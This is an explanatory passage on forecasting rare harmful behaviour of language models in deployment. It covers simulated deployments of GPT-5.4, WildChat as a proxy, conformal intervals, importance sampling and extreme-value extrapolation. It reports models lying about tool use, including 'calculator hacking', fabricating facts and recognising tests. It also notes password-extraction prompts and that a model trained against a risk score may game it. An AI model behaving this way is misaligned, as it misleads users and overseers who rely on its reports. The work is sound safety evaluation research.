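Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Among the disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no unsafe responses from any model and so predicted no change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

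The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The naive forecast of 11.0 was too low by a factor of about three.

### Changed requests and an imperfect simulation

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own deployment, inside the simulation. This gives three rates for each category:

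- **A:** GPT-5.4 answering requests from GPT-5.2's deployment, in the simulation. This is the forecast.
- **B:** GPT-5.4 answering requests from its own deployment, in the simulation.
- **C:** GPT-5.4's rate in production.

The gap between A and B comes from the change in requests, including the earlier replies in each conversation. The gap between B and C comes from differences between the simulation and the product, and it caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

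Importance weights can correct only the gap between A and B. Williams and colleagues suspect that the gap between B and C arose mainly because their software for generating replies differed from the production system. They have since addressed this difference.

The modest effect of changed requests is encouraging, but the test was an easy one because it compared successive versions of one product and measured outcomes in the second and third weeks after release, when people had had little time to find and share wordings that work on the new model. The typical week-to-week variation in harm rates within a release was also larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent traffic is probably the best source of requests.

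The simulated conversations were hard for GPT-5.2 to recognise as tests. It classified 5.4% of production conversations as tests, and the share for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. For every group of traditional evaluations, the share was at least 98.9%.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other outside systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. Without extra information, the imitations fooled a GPT-5.4-based judge 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing, when the model had the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. OpenAI has since run a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly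 half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside evaluators can't draw requests from OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production data. That is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involved much older models.

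WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misalignment. Without that reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody has checked whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and it contains no agent tasks.

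### What an interval around the forecast leaves out

A simulated deployment is a random sample, so a binomial interval around its result is easy to calculate. The table gives this interval for eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, assuming each used about 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | 95% interval | Production rate | Previous model |
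| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 7 to 17 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 11 to 22 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 19 to 33 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 29 to 46 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 112 to 144 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 179 to 218 | 206.8 | 65.0 |

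The forecast for calculator hacking corresponds to about three cases. The upper limit of its interval is 14 times the lower limit, but the production rate is still eight times the upper limit. The interval for fabricated facts is much narrower in relative terms, and it doesn't contain the production rate either.

Across the 20 categories, only 11 of these nominal 95% intervals contain the production rate, two of them barely. The production rates come from a larger sample, so their sampling error explains little of the shortfall. Eight of the other nine intervals were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

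A developer can get a more realistic interval from past errors by using conformal prediction, with the 20 categories as calibration cases. Each category's score is the factor by which its forecast and production rate differ. A 90% interval uses the 19th smallest score, 3.5, which widens the interval for violence from 7 to 17 to 3.2 to 41. A 95% interval uses the largest score, 21, and runs from about 0.6 to 240.

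The same calculation for the naive forecast gives factors of 4.7 for the 90% interval and 5.1 for the 95% interval. Simulation therefore has the narrower 90% interval, but one large forecast error makes its 95% interval much wider.

These wider intervals are valid only if the next forecast's error is exchangeable with the past ones, which is doubtful because all 20 errors come from one release and one version of the software. Better software should make future errors smaller, but a new attack could make them larger. The intervals still give a rough idea of how far off a forecast might be. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of replies would potentially violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards, and warned that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. Allowing for an error of a factor of 3.5 in either direction would give an interval of 0.016%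 to 0.20%.

### Rare responses to a given request

If a simulation of 200,000 conversations finds no cases of some severe harm, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on its rate, about 1.5 per 100,000. Researchers have developed several ways to study rarer harms without millions of conversations, but the results of each method apply to a particular distribution of requests.

Importance sampling over outputs holds the requests fixed and estimates how often the model responds harmfully to each one. Harmful responses can be rare even when the request is openly harmful. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful queries. The model's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 randomly sampled responses was harmful.

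The method described earlier samples from an unsafe version of the model and reweights the harmful responses to match how often the original would produce them. Suppose the original responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version one time in five. An evaluator would expect 0.05 harmful responses in 500 samples from the original and 100 in 500 samples from the unsafe version. Those 100 responses would have an average weight of 0.0005, so their weights would add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

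The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the few samples of that kind get very large weights, and most estimates come out too low. To keep the sample weights moderate, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version start a response and the original finish it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

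Averaging the estimates over a random sample of harmful requests from traffic would estimate h₁. But sampling many responses to each request removes only the noise in the responses. If one request in a million reliably gets a harmful response, an evaluator who tests 1,000 requests will probably miss it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this second kind of rarity by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, and use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

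1. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 requests, for example, about one request in 1,000 reaches the top score.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of their rarity.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

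The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Many distributions, but not all, have tails that become approximately straight on this scale.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of harmful output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

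The highest probability isn't a harm rate, but they also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests gets a harmful response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even if no single request is very risky. With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, it is about 63%. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

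Later work found that the forecasts can fail badly on natural requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most worrying source is a rare kind of request that appears in deployment but not in the test, because the line is then fitted only to the other requests and the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues generated their requests for each substance from a common prompt, which probably made the requests more uniform than real traffic.

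Forecasts become less accurate when deployment requests differ from test requests. In an experiment where prompts tried to extract a secret password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two request distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes if the deployment is large enough, so a small estimated shift does not rule out a large difference in the worst requests.

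To fix this, they fine-tune the model until its risk scores follow a straight line. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by putting the offensive word later in the response.

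### Rare events under an artificial distribution

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its responses. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the vocabulary of a separate "surrogate" model to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). This gives every possible prompt a definite probability.

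RARETRAP then reaches rare behaviour in stages. One test looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort:

1. Eshra and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from those prompts, they made small random changes to the underlying numbers and kept only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,719.
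3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the next threshold was 8,118.
4. Among 1,000 samples above 8,118 tokens, about 335 reached 20,000.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses, while as many random prompts would have produced only about one response that long. In four cases where ordinary sampling was feasible, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

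The experiments covered overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the sense used here. The same procedure could work with a severity score for harm, if the score rises gradually enough to provide intermediate thresholds.

The larger obstacle is the distribution of prompts. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures can be used to compare models under a common distribution but do not estimate prevalence in deployment. Reweighting can't turn these figures into deployment rates, because most real requests are not 40-token strings of this kind and have zero probability under the artificial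 distribution.
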